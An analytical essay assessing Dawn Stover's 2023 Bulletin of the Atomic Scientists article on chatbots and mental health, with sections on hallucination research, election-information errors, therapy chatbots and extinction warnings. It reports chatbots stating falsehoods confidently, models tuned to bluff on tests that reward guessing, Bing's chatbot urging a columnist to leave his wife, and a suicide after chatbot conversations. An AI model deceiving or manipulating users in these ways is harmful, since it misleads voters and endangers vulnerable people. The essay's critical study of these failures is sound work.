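# Dawn Stover on AI hype and industry claims in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

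## Who Dawn Stover is and what she has written about AI

Dawn Stover is a science journalist and a contributing editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine about nuclear war and other threats to civilisation. She writes mostly about the environment and health, and only occasionally about artificial intelligence. Her main article on AI, *Will AI make us crazy?* (Stover, 2023), argued that experts and reporters were paying little attention to how chatbots such as ChatGPT might affect their users' minds. It appeared in September 2023, during a public dispute over AI hype, meaning claims about AI's power, benefits or dangers that go beyond the evidence.

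According to her biography at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Dawn Stover worked at Harper's magazine before spending 20 years as an editor at Popular Science, which was then the world's largest-circulation consumer science magazine. She also taught science reporting at New York University for five years as an adjunct. Her articles have appeared in publications including New Scientist, The New York Times, High Country News and Backpacker. Her author page on the news site Common Dreams, *Dawn Stover*, adds that she lives in the Pacific Northwest, that one of her articles is in the 2010 volume of Best American Science and Nature Writing, and that another won a special citation from a prize for environmental journalism in the American West.

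Her work centres more on climate than on computing. The top essay on *Dawn Stover*, her page at the environmental news site Grist, compares the sudden turns of Covid-19 in a Washington state nursing home with the planet's response to warming. She took a similar approach in 2023, when she used the evidence on teenagers and social media to discuss chatbots.

Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, founded the Bulletin in Chicago in 1945. It is best known for the Doomsday Clock, a yearly judgement of how close humanity is to a human-made catastrophe. According to CJR's *Q&A* (2023) with John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor in chief, the magazine in 2020 gave about 40 percent of its attention to nuclear weapons and 40 percent to climate, and treated "disruptive technologies", including AI, as a multiplier of both threats. Slovic and Lin (2026)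 apply similar reasoning in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, arguing that existing AI could speed up escalation in a crisis and overwhelm decision-makers with information.

### The year of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had a million users within five days and a hundred million a month within two months, according to *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet*, an essay in The Newyorker (Halpern, 2023). Stover also gives the figure of a hundred million, but she keeps the word "estimated", which Halpern drops. Stover noted that growth had begun to slow in May, though Halpern wrote that the number of monthly users had nearly doubled by December. Google brought out its own chatbot, Bard, and Microsoft put OpenAI's model into its search engine, Bing. People began to speak of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or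 video.

Enthusiasm and alarm about AI rose together. At the end of May 2023, leading figures in the field, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Ask Me Anything ◕‿◕*, Bareis (2026) later used company websites, blog posts and interviews by Silicon Valley figures, and New York Times articles to trace how ChatGPT's reputation grew. Bareis concluded that a small group of privileged promoters and a media frenzy had together driven the hype. If that is right, newspapers helped create what sceptical journalists then had to debunk, and Stover, who drew much of her material from the press, was working partly from coverage shaped by that hype.

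### How a 2023 chatbot worked

Stover briefly explains how chatbots work. Developers "scrape" enormous amounts of text from the internet. Some of it comes from sources that people edit and correct, such as news articles and Wikipedia, but much of it comes from less trustworthy sources. The chatbot then produces answers based on how likely words are to follow one another. Scientific American gave a similar outline. Her explanation is correct but limited, and a fuller one is useful because her worries about false answers depend on the details.

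Behind the chatbot is a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. During training, the program takes a stretch of real text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might follow. It then checks its guess against the token that really did follow, and adjusts its internal numbers, of which there are billions, so that the right token would get a slightly higher probability next time. For a text made of the tokens w₁ to wₙ, the model is estimating

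P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Training pushes this product up across the whole collection of text. When someone asks the finished model a question, it treats the question as the opening of a text, picks a likely next token, adds it to the end, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

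In the formula, each prediction depends on everything earlier in the conversation, up to the limit of what the model can take in, which lets a chatbot respond sensibly to a question that nobody has worded that way before. Stover's phrase about words being "typically strung together" could suggest a table of which word tends to follow which, but that picture is too simple because it leaves out the earlier conversation.

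The same procedure also explains much of chatbots' inaccuracy, because no step in it checks whether a sentence is true. Suppose a user asks when an obscure magazine first appeared. The model might give "1945" a probability of 0.30 and "1947" a probability of 0.25 (the numbers are invented for illustration), and it could print either year in the same assured tone. The industry calls a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact a "hallucination". Stover wrote that AI developers did not understand why chatbots make things up. That was fair for a particular wrong name or date, since the cause is often very hard to trace. The general tendency is easier to explain, and she came close to the reason when she observed that training does not teach chatbots to distinguish truth from lies.

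She mentions "reinforcement learning with human feedback" as the method by which developers hope to get rid of hallucinations over time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already using it to fine-tune their chatbots after the text-processing stage, according to the AI Now Institute's *America already has an AI underclass*, though a reader of her account could easily conclude that it was still to come. The method is a large part of why ChatGPT felt like talking to a person. In the usual version, people compare sample answers and mark the ones they prefer. A second model learns from those marks to predict what people will like, and developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with the second model.

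So the chatbots whose mistakes Stover described had already been trained with human feedback. This training can reduce errors, but it directly rewards answers that raters approve of, and a rater who has no time to look something up may well prefer a fluent wrong answer to a hesitant right one.

Two smaller points in her description are too sweeping. She says that developers chose the training data more for quantity than for quality. Quantity mattered, but OpenAI reported in 2020 that it had filtered web pages for quality and given extra weight to books and Wikipedia when training GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. She also says that users typically cannot tell where a chatbot got its information. That was true of ChatGPT when most people first used it, but Bing's chatbot, which could search the web, attached links to many of its answers.

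### The September 2023 issue

Stover's article appeared in a special issue of the Bulletin's magazine, "The hype, peril, and promise of artificial intelligence". In its 11 September newsletter, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) described the issue as an attempt to find out whether people can manage AI so that the good far outweighs the bad. It also disclosed that ChatGPT-3.5, the version then free to the public, had written the introduction "on behalf of" the editor in chief. At least one library catalogue lists the *Introduction* under the editor's name, as Mecklin (2023), so anyone who found it there would think a person had written it. In her own article, a few pages later, Stover warned that no tool could reliably distinguish AI-generated text from human writing.

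Sara Goudarzi, the Bulletin's disruptive technologies editor, not Dawn Stover, wrote the direct attack on chatbot hype in this issue. In the six-page article *Popping the chatbot hype balloon*, Goudarzi (2023) explains how chatbots work and uses that explanation to judge which fears about them are sound. The two writers would be easy to confuse because a newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) on 14 September promoted the hype article by "Bulletin editor Sara Goudarzi" directly above an article by "Bulletin editor Dawn Stover" about dog owners who refuse rabies vaccines. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) credited Goudarzi again when it recommended the hype article a year later.

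Stover's scepticism about the industry is understated in "Will AI make us crazy?", which never uses the word "hype". It shows mostly in how she quotes the companies and in her objections to their vocabulary.

The magazine's other articles can't be taken as her opinions either. Mecklin told CJR that staff and contributors had always offered a variety of sometimes conflicting views, citing as an example an article that the Bulletin's chief executive had co-written for Newsweek that May, under a headline calling AI the nuclear bomb of the 21st century. A few months later, Goudarzi described chatbots as "hardly the stuff of science fiction".

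### A short record

Stover has written three known pieces that deal with AI or come near it, all for the Bulletin. The earliest, *Garlin Gilchrist* (Stover, 2018), was published on 28 June 2018. In it she interviews Gilchrist, the director of a new centre for social media responsibility at the University of Michigan, about fake news and "deep fakes", recordings digitally manipulated so that, for example, a politician appears to say things he never said. Gilchrist feared an "information apocalypse" in which people can no longer tell fact from fiction and give up trying. He wanted a response on the scale of the Manhattan Project, with social scientists working alongside engineers.

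Those were Gilchrist's views, which Stover did not necessarily share. But Stover expressed a very similar fear herself five years later in the second piece, the magazine article of 11 September 2023. She writes that with AI added to existing political divisions, it may become impossible for people to sort fact from fiction. The third piece is another interview, with Lawrence Norden on the security of American elections. It is undated on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *artificial intelligence* page, but it is probably from 2024 because it appears just below articles from the run-up to that November's election.

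Two interviews and one article, none of them a column, are a very small body of work, even for her own magazine. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) said that AI had taken up a generous share of its pages in 2023, but the Norden interview is the only one of the twelve articles on its part of the topic page that is hers. Stover may well have written about computers or robots during her two decades at Popular Science, but those stories would tell us little about her opinion of chatbots that did not yet exist. Any account of her view of AI therefore rests almost entirely on one text from 2023, and it would be unfair to read that text as her verdict on the systems of 2026.

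Stover seems to have built the article from published material rather than her own interviews. Of its 17 references, six are press or magazine reports and three come from US health authorities. Two are research papers, one on a hospital's suicide screening and one based on interviews with 14 users of a single app. The rest include a letter to Nature, a senator's Twitter thread, a philosopher's online essay and the websites of two AI companies. Her title is a question, and these sources are a reasonable basis for saying that a danger deserves study but a thin one for saying how large it is.

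"Will AI make us crazy?" begins with Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, who worried less about AI destroying humanity than about people using it to become unintelligible to one another and going mad as a result. Stover also cites figures on rising mental illness in the United States and evidence linking heavy social media use to depression and anxiety in adolescents. She suggests that chatbots could make matters worse. People might become dependent on AI companions, meaning chatbots designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Students might stop thinking and writing for themselves, and confident falsehoods might erode the shared facts that people need to understand each other. She grants that chatbots have advantages in mental health care, since they are cheap, available at any hour and, for some patients, easier to talk to than a doctor. But she also describes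 a Belgian man who took his own life after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on an app called Chai. In the article's abstract, Stover frames these concerns as a matter of public health and complains that health experts interested in AI mostly see a promising treatment and seldom a possible cause of illness. The article ends, without comment, on a prediction by the company behind Chai that in two years half of all people would have an AI best friend.

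## How she treats company claims about AI

Stover usually quotes what a company says about itself, whether an admission or a boast, alongside something that makes the reader doubt it. She seldom contradicts the company outright. In "Will AI make us crazy?" she takes this approach when discussing the accuracy of chatbots, their use in therapy and, in the last sentence, their future as friends.

### False answers

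Stover first objects to the word "hallucinations", which she says technology developers use "euphemistically" for chatbot falsehoods. That seems right, because the word suggests a symptom that befalls a patient rather than an error that somebody has to correct, like a wrong date in an encyclopaedia. OpenAI researchers Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) keep the word in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, but note that the fault differs fundamentally from what a hallucinating person experiences. Stover's own terms aren't neutral either, and "false answer" would have been plainer. She says that chatbots "make stuff up" and that users can't tell when one is "BS-ing", which suggests a speaker who is careless about the truth.

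She relies on OpenAI for evidence of ChatGPT's errors, citing its admission that the chatbot "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". This is better evidence than a boast, since a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product. But the admission does OpenAI little harm, because a company that has warned its customers is in a stronger position when they complain. "Sometimes" could also mean one answer in five or one in five hundred, and Stover does not press for a rate.

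She also repeats OpenAI's explanation of why the fault is hard to fix, but leaves out a useful part. She says that training a chatbot to be more cautious makes it more likely to decline to answer. OpenAI's complaint was that a more cautious model declines questions it could have answered correctly. The omission matters because users lose little when a chatbot declines a question it would have got wrong.

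Her best example comes from The New York Times, whose reporters asked ChatGPT, Bard and Bing when the newspaper had first reported on artificial intelligence. All three repeatedly gave detailed, plausible and false answers. The question was clever because the newspaper could check the answer in its own archive and almost nobody else would have known it. But a single question can only show that the leading products could fail in this way, not how often they did.

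Stover concedes that chatbots "generally provide reliable information", but writes that people may therefore come to trust them more than they should. She adds that chatbots sound completely confident even when they are wrong, and that children may be worse than adults at noticing.

Whether greater reliability really makes things worse depends on how much people checked before. Suppose a share e of answers is false and users check a share c of all answers, catching every error they check. The share of answers that are false and slip through is then

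e × (1 − c)

In an invented example, 30 percent of a chatbot's answers are false and users check 80 percent of them, which leaves 6 answers in 100 both false and unchecked. If the chatbot improves until only 10 percent are false, but users relax and check just 10 percent, that number rises to 9, so the better chatbot misleads them more. But if users had checked only half the answers before relaxing to 10 percent, the number would have fallen from 15 to 9. Her argument therefore works for careful users who grow lazy, but much less well for people who never checked. She offers no evidence about which group is larger. People also ask more questions of a tool they trust, so the number of false beliefs could grow even while the share of false answers falls.

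### Do developers know the cause?

Stover's most sweeping statement about the industry, that developers do not understand why chatbots make things up, was soon out of date. Two months after her article, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala offered a statistical explanation in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which cites the same New York Times article she used. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI, extended that explanation and wrote that hallucinations "need not be mysterious".

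Their argument starts from an easier task than writing. Take all the plausible statements of some kind, for example about people's birthdays, and divide them into valid ones (V) and errors (E). Now make a quiz in which half the items come from real, error-free training text and half are errors picked at random, and ask for each item whether it is valid. Any language model can take this quiz. One looks up the probability the model gives to the statement and counts the answer as "valid" if the probability is above a set threshold, 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The paper proves that

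err ≥ 2 × err_quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_quiz is the share of quiz items it sorts wrongly, and δ measures how far off its probabilities are at the threshold. δ is usually small after ordinary training. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So a model that sorts 10 percent of the quiz items wrongly will produce falsehoods at least about 20 percent of the time.

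A model is bound to get some facts in the quiz wrong because they follow no pattern. It can learn spelling from millions of examples, but knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help it work out another. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong right after training on that text. The date of a newspaper's first article on AI is probably also a fact without a pattern.

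Stover wrote that chatbots make "inexplicable errors" even when their training material is accurate. The proof, which assumes perfectly accurate training text, confirms that such errors occur, but they are no longer inexplicable.

The second half of the explanation is that developers afterwards tune their models to do well on tests that reward guessing. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 20 percent chance of guessing a date correctly therefore scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, while the tenth gave some. Tuning models for such tests trains them to present guesses as answers. In an example from the paper, Kalai asked a model from the Chinese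 company DeepSeek for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t with each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90 percent, the penalty is 9 points. A model with 60 percent confidence would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 on average by guessing, so it would score better by responding "I don't know." With 95 percent confidence, it would score better by answering.

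This account is somewhat convenient for OpenAI because it places much of the blame on tests that the whole industry shares. No company has to train its models to do well on a leaderboard. False answers aren't mathematically unavoidable either, because a model could avoid them by always saying "I don't know", although customers wouldn't pay for a model that did this.

The newer explanation does not excuse the companies either. Stover's version allowed developers to plead ignorance, but they can no longer do so if they know that their tests reward bluffing and keep using them. Her doubts that human feedback would cure hallucinations have held up. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, but report that the latest models of 2025 still hallucinated.

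### Physics problems and voting deadlines

Stover includes "simple math problems" among the things chatbots get wrong, but this is now badly out of date. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are language models that can search the literature and write and run programs, on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Each problem had an answer that was easy to check and hard to guess, and the agents received no hints. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need considerably longer. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 final answers right at an average cost of under $3 a problem. Without web access it still scored 92 percent. Several answers first marked wrong were in fact right, because the human solution contained the mistake.

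The physicists describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which someone adapts a known technique to a new case, and they say that choosing the right question is a separate skill. Scores varied widely between products, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model anyone can download, reached only 54 percent with web access. The grading covered only final answers, so it can't show whether GPT-6 Astra would have expressed doubt about the one it missed, which matters almost as much to Stover's argument about trust as the score does.

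Chatbots did far worse on questions that any county election office could answer. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR on a study of seven AI services before the November midterm elections. In October, 13.9 percent of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent had errors that could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit behind the study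 said it had got comparable results on the ordinary website.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), a release from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, covers 151,872 answers on 63 closely fought races and reports significant gaps between the responses to questions in English and in Spanish. The answers carried 1,571,181 citations, or about ten each. Stover had complained that users typically couldn't tell where a chatbot got its information. In 2026 they often had too many sources to check, since few people will open ten links to confirm a registration deadline.

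Other tests produced higher figures, mostly because they counted different things. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, described a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated, but an incomplete answer need not be false. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on many news topics to four chatbots. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, a measure that counts even a long answer with a single mistake. In February 2024, Fortune (2024) reported on a workshop whose participants judged more than half of five models' answers to voters' questions inaccurate. Chatbots have probably improved since then, but comparing that result with the 14 percent figure can't show by how much, because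 the questions, products and judges were all different.

The theory of Kalai and colleagues suggests part of the reason why systems of the same generation do so well at physics and so badly at polling dates. A physics calculation follows rules that a model can learn, and an agent can run a program to carry it out. A registration deadline varies from state to state and, like a birthday, can't be worked out from other facts. It can also change, leaving the wrong date on old web pages. Searching the web helps, but Kalai and colleagues point out that training on right-or-wrong tests still encourages a model to guess when the search turns up nothing clear. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the physicists tested leading agents with a full set of tools, while the election study tested services that the public uses every day.

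Stover's concession seems stronger given this unevenness. People who have used a chatbot for months of work with reliable results get no warning that its answer about the election is less reliable, since it uses the same tone for both. They would learn to be wary if it were wrong half the time.

### The case for chatbot therapy

Stover is more generous to the industry on therapy than on anything else. She grants that a chatbot is cheap and always available, and that it can see a practically unlimited number of clients, encourage them often and remind them to take their medication. Most of these advantages concern access, which is useful only if the chatbot helps, and she cites no trial on whether it does.

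Stover says chatbots are good at analysing patient data, and supports this with the one clinical study she cites. Researchers at Vanderbilt University combined a machine-learning algorithm with face-to-face screening of adult patients at a major hospital. The combination predicted suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts better than face-to-face screening alone. But the algorithm calculated risk from hospital records and did not converse with patients, so it was not a chatbot. Predicting a suicide attempt is also different from preventing one. Stover notices the industry's loose use of "hallucination", yet here she uses "AI" to cover two quite different technologies and credits chatbots with a result from the other one.

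She is skeptical partly because of who is enthusiastic about AI. She notes that mental health start-ups had attracted more venture capital in recent years than apps for any other medical issue. She also remarks that a Google search for "artificial intelligence" and "mental health" brings up many promising results, "leaving aside Google's obvious bias toward AI". This is the weakest argument in the article. Google certainly had a commercial interest in AI, but she gives no evidence that it affected the search results, and people building a treatment naturally write more about it than anyone else does. An interest in the outcome is a reason to examine a claim closely, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

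The history she tells is more persuasive. In 1966 the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote Eliza, a program that spoofed a therapist, and was alarmed when people embraced it. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could be alone with it. If people could become attached to a program that simple, a user's enthusiasm is poor evidence that a chatbot helps them, and only a controlled trial can show whether it does.

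Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published such a trial in March 2025. They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built, for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, scores on a standard symptom questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Participants with anxiety or a risk of eating disorders also improved more with the chatbot than without it.

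This is real evidence of benefit, and Stover had nothing like it in 2023. But the headline figure in Dartmouth's announcement, a 51 percent average drop in depression symptoms, overstates the chatbot's effect, because some of that improvement would have come anyway, as it did for the people on the waiting list. A waiting list is also a weak comparison. People on it know they are getting nothing, so the trial can't separate the effect of Therabot's advice from the effect of hope and attention, or show how Therabot compares with a human therapist.

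The Dartmouth researchers designed Therabot for patients and monitored its conversations so they could step in. Stover worried about people in need of professional help who turn to chatbots "not trained for that", such as the one on the Chai app that a Belgian man used before his death. A good result for a supervised, purpose-built program is little evidence that a general chatbot would help those people, though a company selling one might want them to believe it is.

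### An AI best friend for half of humanity

Stover ends with a forecast from Chai's makers that within two years half of all people would have an AI best friend. Placed straight after the death of one of the app's users, the sales pitch reads as a threat. The ending is effective, but it doesn't make clear whether she believed the forecast, and if she didn't, she was alarming readers with something she thought was nonsense.

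She also cites the company's website in that last paragraph for the statement that people use Chai to discuss loneliness, eating disorders and insomnia. Trusting the website is easier to defend here, since a company can see what its customers do on its app but knows no more than anyone else about the best friends of half the world's population.

The two-year forecast is hard to check. Stover lists the web page as undated, so the exact start of the two years is unknown, and Chai's makers did not explain what would count as a best friend. Counted from her article, the latest reasonable starting point, the two years ended in September 2025.

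The forecast had not come true by then, or a year later. A 2026 Pew Research Center survey, which McQue's report mentions, found that about half of American adults used AI chatbots. For the forecast to hold even in the United States, nearly all of those users would have to regard a chatbot as a best friend.

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children's use of media, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the spring of 2025. It found that 72 percent had tried an AI companion at least once and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month. But only about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, a category that included practising conversation and role-play as well as friendship.

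## What she says news coverage and extinction warnings leave out

Stover criticizes the coverage of AI in only a few sentences of "Will AI make us crazy?". She writes that researchers, reporters and policy makers were giving "a tremendous amount of attention" to AI safety and ethics, but that there had been "relatively little examination" of whether people who rely on chatbots might use their own minds and creativity less. She adds that the media had also concentrated on jobs and education.

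Stover objects to what reporters chose to cover. She doesn't accuse them of repeating marketing, a common complaint in 2023. She also says few people were asking whether chatbots could drive humans crazy, but she directs that complaint at the healthcare and technology industries, not at reporters. The two complaints are easy to confuse, but the evidence for them differs.

Education is Stover's best example of how reporters could cover a subject at length and still miss the question she cared about. They had written a good deal about plagiarism, and she retells two of their stories. A professor at Texas A&M University failed an entire class because ChatGPT's responses wrongly identified it as the author of every essay, and a student at the University of California, Davis had to defend herself after software flagged her paper as AI-written. Stover then turns to the philosopher Robert Hanna,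 who worried less about cheating than that students would stop thinking for themselves.

Her evidence about the health field is weaker. It includes a Google search, and she comments in an aside on the company's bias, but her search terms probably affected the results more. A search for "chatbot" and "addiction" might well have found people in the field who are worried.

### Three views of the extinction warnings

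Stover opens with warnings that a "malevolently misaligned" AI system could destroy humanity, then says this isn't what most worries Jaron Lanier and turns to his fear. She mentions the warnings only once more, placing them "at one extreme" of the worries about AI, and never says whether she thinks they are right.

"Malevolently" is a poor choice of word. A misaligned system pursues goals its makers didn't intend, and most people who fear one think it could do enormous damage without ill will. The contrast with Lanier is also weaker than it looks, because in his version humanity dies out too, through insanity. That may be why an article on mental health suited this magazine. CJR reported that its editor, John Mecklin, said in 2022 that existential issues must come first, or there would be no civilisation left for the others.

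The best-known warning is the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin that day that more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals had signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The statement is 22 words long because the signatories didn't necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's executive director, told The New York Times that a long menu of proposals would have diluted the message. Leaving out the details made the statement easier to sign but gave critics no particular scenario to examine.

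Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, responded on Twitter that "AI bros" were screaming "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from their own practices, including data theft, wasteful energy use, scaling up biases, and polluting the information ecosystem. That August, she and Alex Hanna made the case at greater length in a Scientific American article, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. They argued that the real threats were wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice, and health care.

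Bender has held to this view. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her telling the BBC that the companies' alarms were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". By 2026, the physics results of Chandra and colleagues had made her view much harder to defend.

Her charge concerns both the signatories' motive and the warnings' effect. The motive is plausible for a chief executive with a product to sell, but much less so for a university researcher such as Yoshua Bengio, who also signed. Hendrycks replied in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and also reckless to ignore them. Studies of news coverage offer some evidence on whether the warnings drew attention away from present harms.

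Goudarzi was sceptical too, but questioned whether the fears were well founded rather than whose interests they serve, as Bender does. In the May article, Goudarzi asked why companies would release and keep improving a technology that frightened them so much. AI isn't a tsunami, Goudarzi argued, and if it causes existential worry, perhaps its makers should slow down. In the September issue, Goudarzi separated concrete concerns, such as bias, misinformation and the harvesting of personal data, from the fear of machines with human-like minds. This approach is fairer to the people who signed, but in the May article Goudarzi also argued that language models "aren't very good at innovating" because of how they work. The physics results suggest that we can't infer these systems' limits from a description of how they predict text.

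Stover says news coverage and extinction warnings leave out damage to users' minds. Two sceptics' lists of present harms, in Bender's tweet and Goudarzi's May article, also omit it.

Mecklin was milder than Bender or Goudarzi. He told CJR that the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take AI's possible downsides seriously and start managing the technology. He described Goudarzi's May article as simply reporting the statement and the different views of it, but the article also openly questioned the signatories. CJR's interviewer asked whether AI developers who warn about the technology are so different from the Manhattan Project veterans who founded the Bulletin. Mecklin answered that he didn't see a discontinuity. Hendrycks drew the same parallel, but it is loose because the Bulletin's founders weren't running companies that sold the technology they warned about.

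### What reporters covered

*How the media is covering ChatGPT*, in the Columbia Journalism Review, examines the first six months of coverage. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism interviewed academics and journalists, and counted how often online and television news mentioned ChatGPT. Online coverage rose sharply only in January and February 2023, around the time Microsoft and Google announced their own chatbots. On television, the business channel CNBC mentioned ChatGPT most often. CNN and Fox News covered education, the workplace and jobs, much as Stover said, although the counts measure only how often ChatGPT was mentioned, not what people said about it.

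Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, said in an interview that coverage tended to follow companies' claims about what their technology will do, a criticism Stover never makes. Jenna Burrell, of the research institute Data & Society, said the concentration of money and power in a few hands had been overlooked. Felix Simon, of the Oxford Internet Institute, said the same of bias, climate impact and newsrooms' future dependence on technology companies. Nobody quoted in the piece mentions users' mental health. Because their job is to notice gaps in the news, this omission supports Stover's view that coverage leaves the subject out.

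A larger study offers weak evidence for the same conclusion. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, sorted 24,827 English-language articles from January 2018 to November 2023 into ten topics, including business, education, healthcare and regulation. None of the ten concerns effects on users' minds. But the researchers fixed the topics before they labelled the articles, so a story about a user's breakdown could have ended up under healthcare or "miscellaneous". About an eighth of the collection (3,076 items) also came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute press releases written mostly by organisations about themselves.

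The best test comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify the harms described in 42,853 articles on AI from January 2022 to October 2024. The model found harms in 16,312 of them. Of these, 50.6 percent mentioned harms to society, such as lost jobs or political deception, and 32.9 percent mentioned legal harms, such as discrimination or breaches of privacy, while 14.2 percent mentioned "cognitive" risks and 7.2 percent mentioned existential ones.

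The cognitive category is very close to Stover's subject, since it covers over-reliance on AI, loss of human creativity, and mental and emotional harm. One article in seven is hardly silence. Measured against all the AI articles in the collection, though, the share is

0.142 × 16,312 / 42,853 ≈ 0.054

or about one in twenty. Mental and emotional harm on its own was rarer still, at 1.89 percent of the 1,060 harms that two of the researchers classified by hand. Allaham and colleagues were themselves surprised that such severe risks to individuals got so little attention. So the evidence of neglect is stronger for mental illness than for over-reliance, even though over-reliance is what she accused reporters of overlooking.

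These figures fit poorly with Bender's argument. If talk of extinction had pushed present harms out of the news, articles would probably not mention discrimination and privacy several times as often as extinction. The study has weaknesses. It counts a passing mention the same as a front-page investigation, leaves out most articles behind paywalls, and includes articles from the year after Stover wrote. GPT-4o also put about 15 percent of the hand-checked harms into a plainly wrong category, but errors on that scale are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

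Politicians may have been more impressed by the warnings than newspaper journalists were. Bareis notes that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction sentence in a major speech on 13 September 2023, two days after Stover's article appeared.

### How the hype was made

Unlike Stover, Bareis traced how ChatGPT's reputation grew. Bareis found four recurring metaphors and storylines in material covering six chatbots' websites, 17 prominent technology figures and 86 New York Times articles published between November 2022 and August 2024.

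In the first storyline, OpenAI presented a text predictor as a source of knowledge, inviting visitors to its landing page to "Ask me anything!" In the second, journalists and users focused on the chatbots' uncanny behavior, most famously when the Times columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Bing's chatbot urged him to leave his wife. The third was the battle between technology giants. The Times went further than the companies in promoting this storyline, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Roose that the word "race" sometimes concerned him. The last was the choice between apocalypse and salvation, and Bareis counts the extinction statement as part of it.

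Bareis's findings support a complaint Stover didn't make, that reporters amplified the industry's story. They offer little evidence about the complaint she did make, because Bareis chose articles that dealt especially with what chatbots could do, so the sample was unlikely to include many about what chatbots do to people. Bareis also writes that the apocalypse narrative "silenced" questions about who owns and controls AI, but doesn't count how often newspapers raised those questions before or after the warnings.

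### Was the subject really neglected?

Three of the six press reports in Stover's own reference list deal with AI and mental health, so the subject had reached prominent publications. The Guardian interviewed Lanier, The New Yorker asked whether AI could treat mental illness, and Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported the Belgian man's death. Nature had also printed a letter warning that generative AI could worsen the effects of social media. Roose's article on Bing might count too, since the conversation left him "deeply unsettled", according to the headline, but the excitement was mostly about the machine.

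Stover's phrase "relatively little" is consistent with there being a few striking articles, and the New Yorker piece fits her claim that experts saw AI mainly as a treatment. Still, a reader could conclude that almost nobody but Lanier had raised the matter, when much of her material came from journalists who had.

One later study is weak evidence about news coverage in 2023, although its results seem to support her. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched for news reports from November 2022 onwards that linked a specific psychiatric crisis to a chatbot. All 71 articles they included date from September 2025 to January 2026, probably because they screened only the first 100 Google News results for each search, which favoured recent stories. Motherboard's report of March 2023 isn't among the 71,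 though it appears to meet their criteria.

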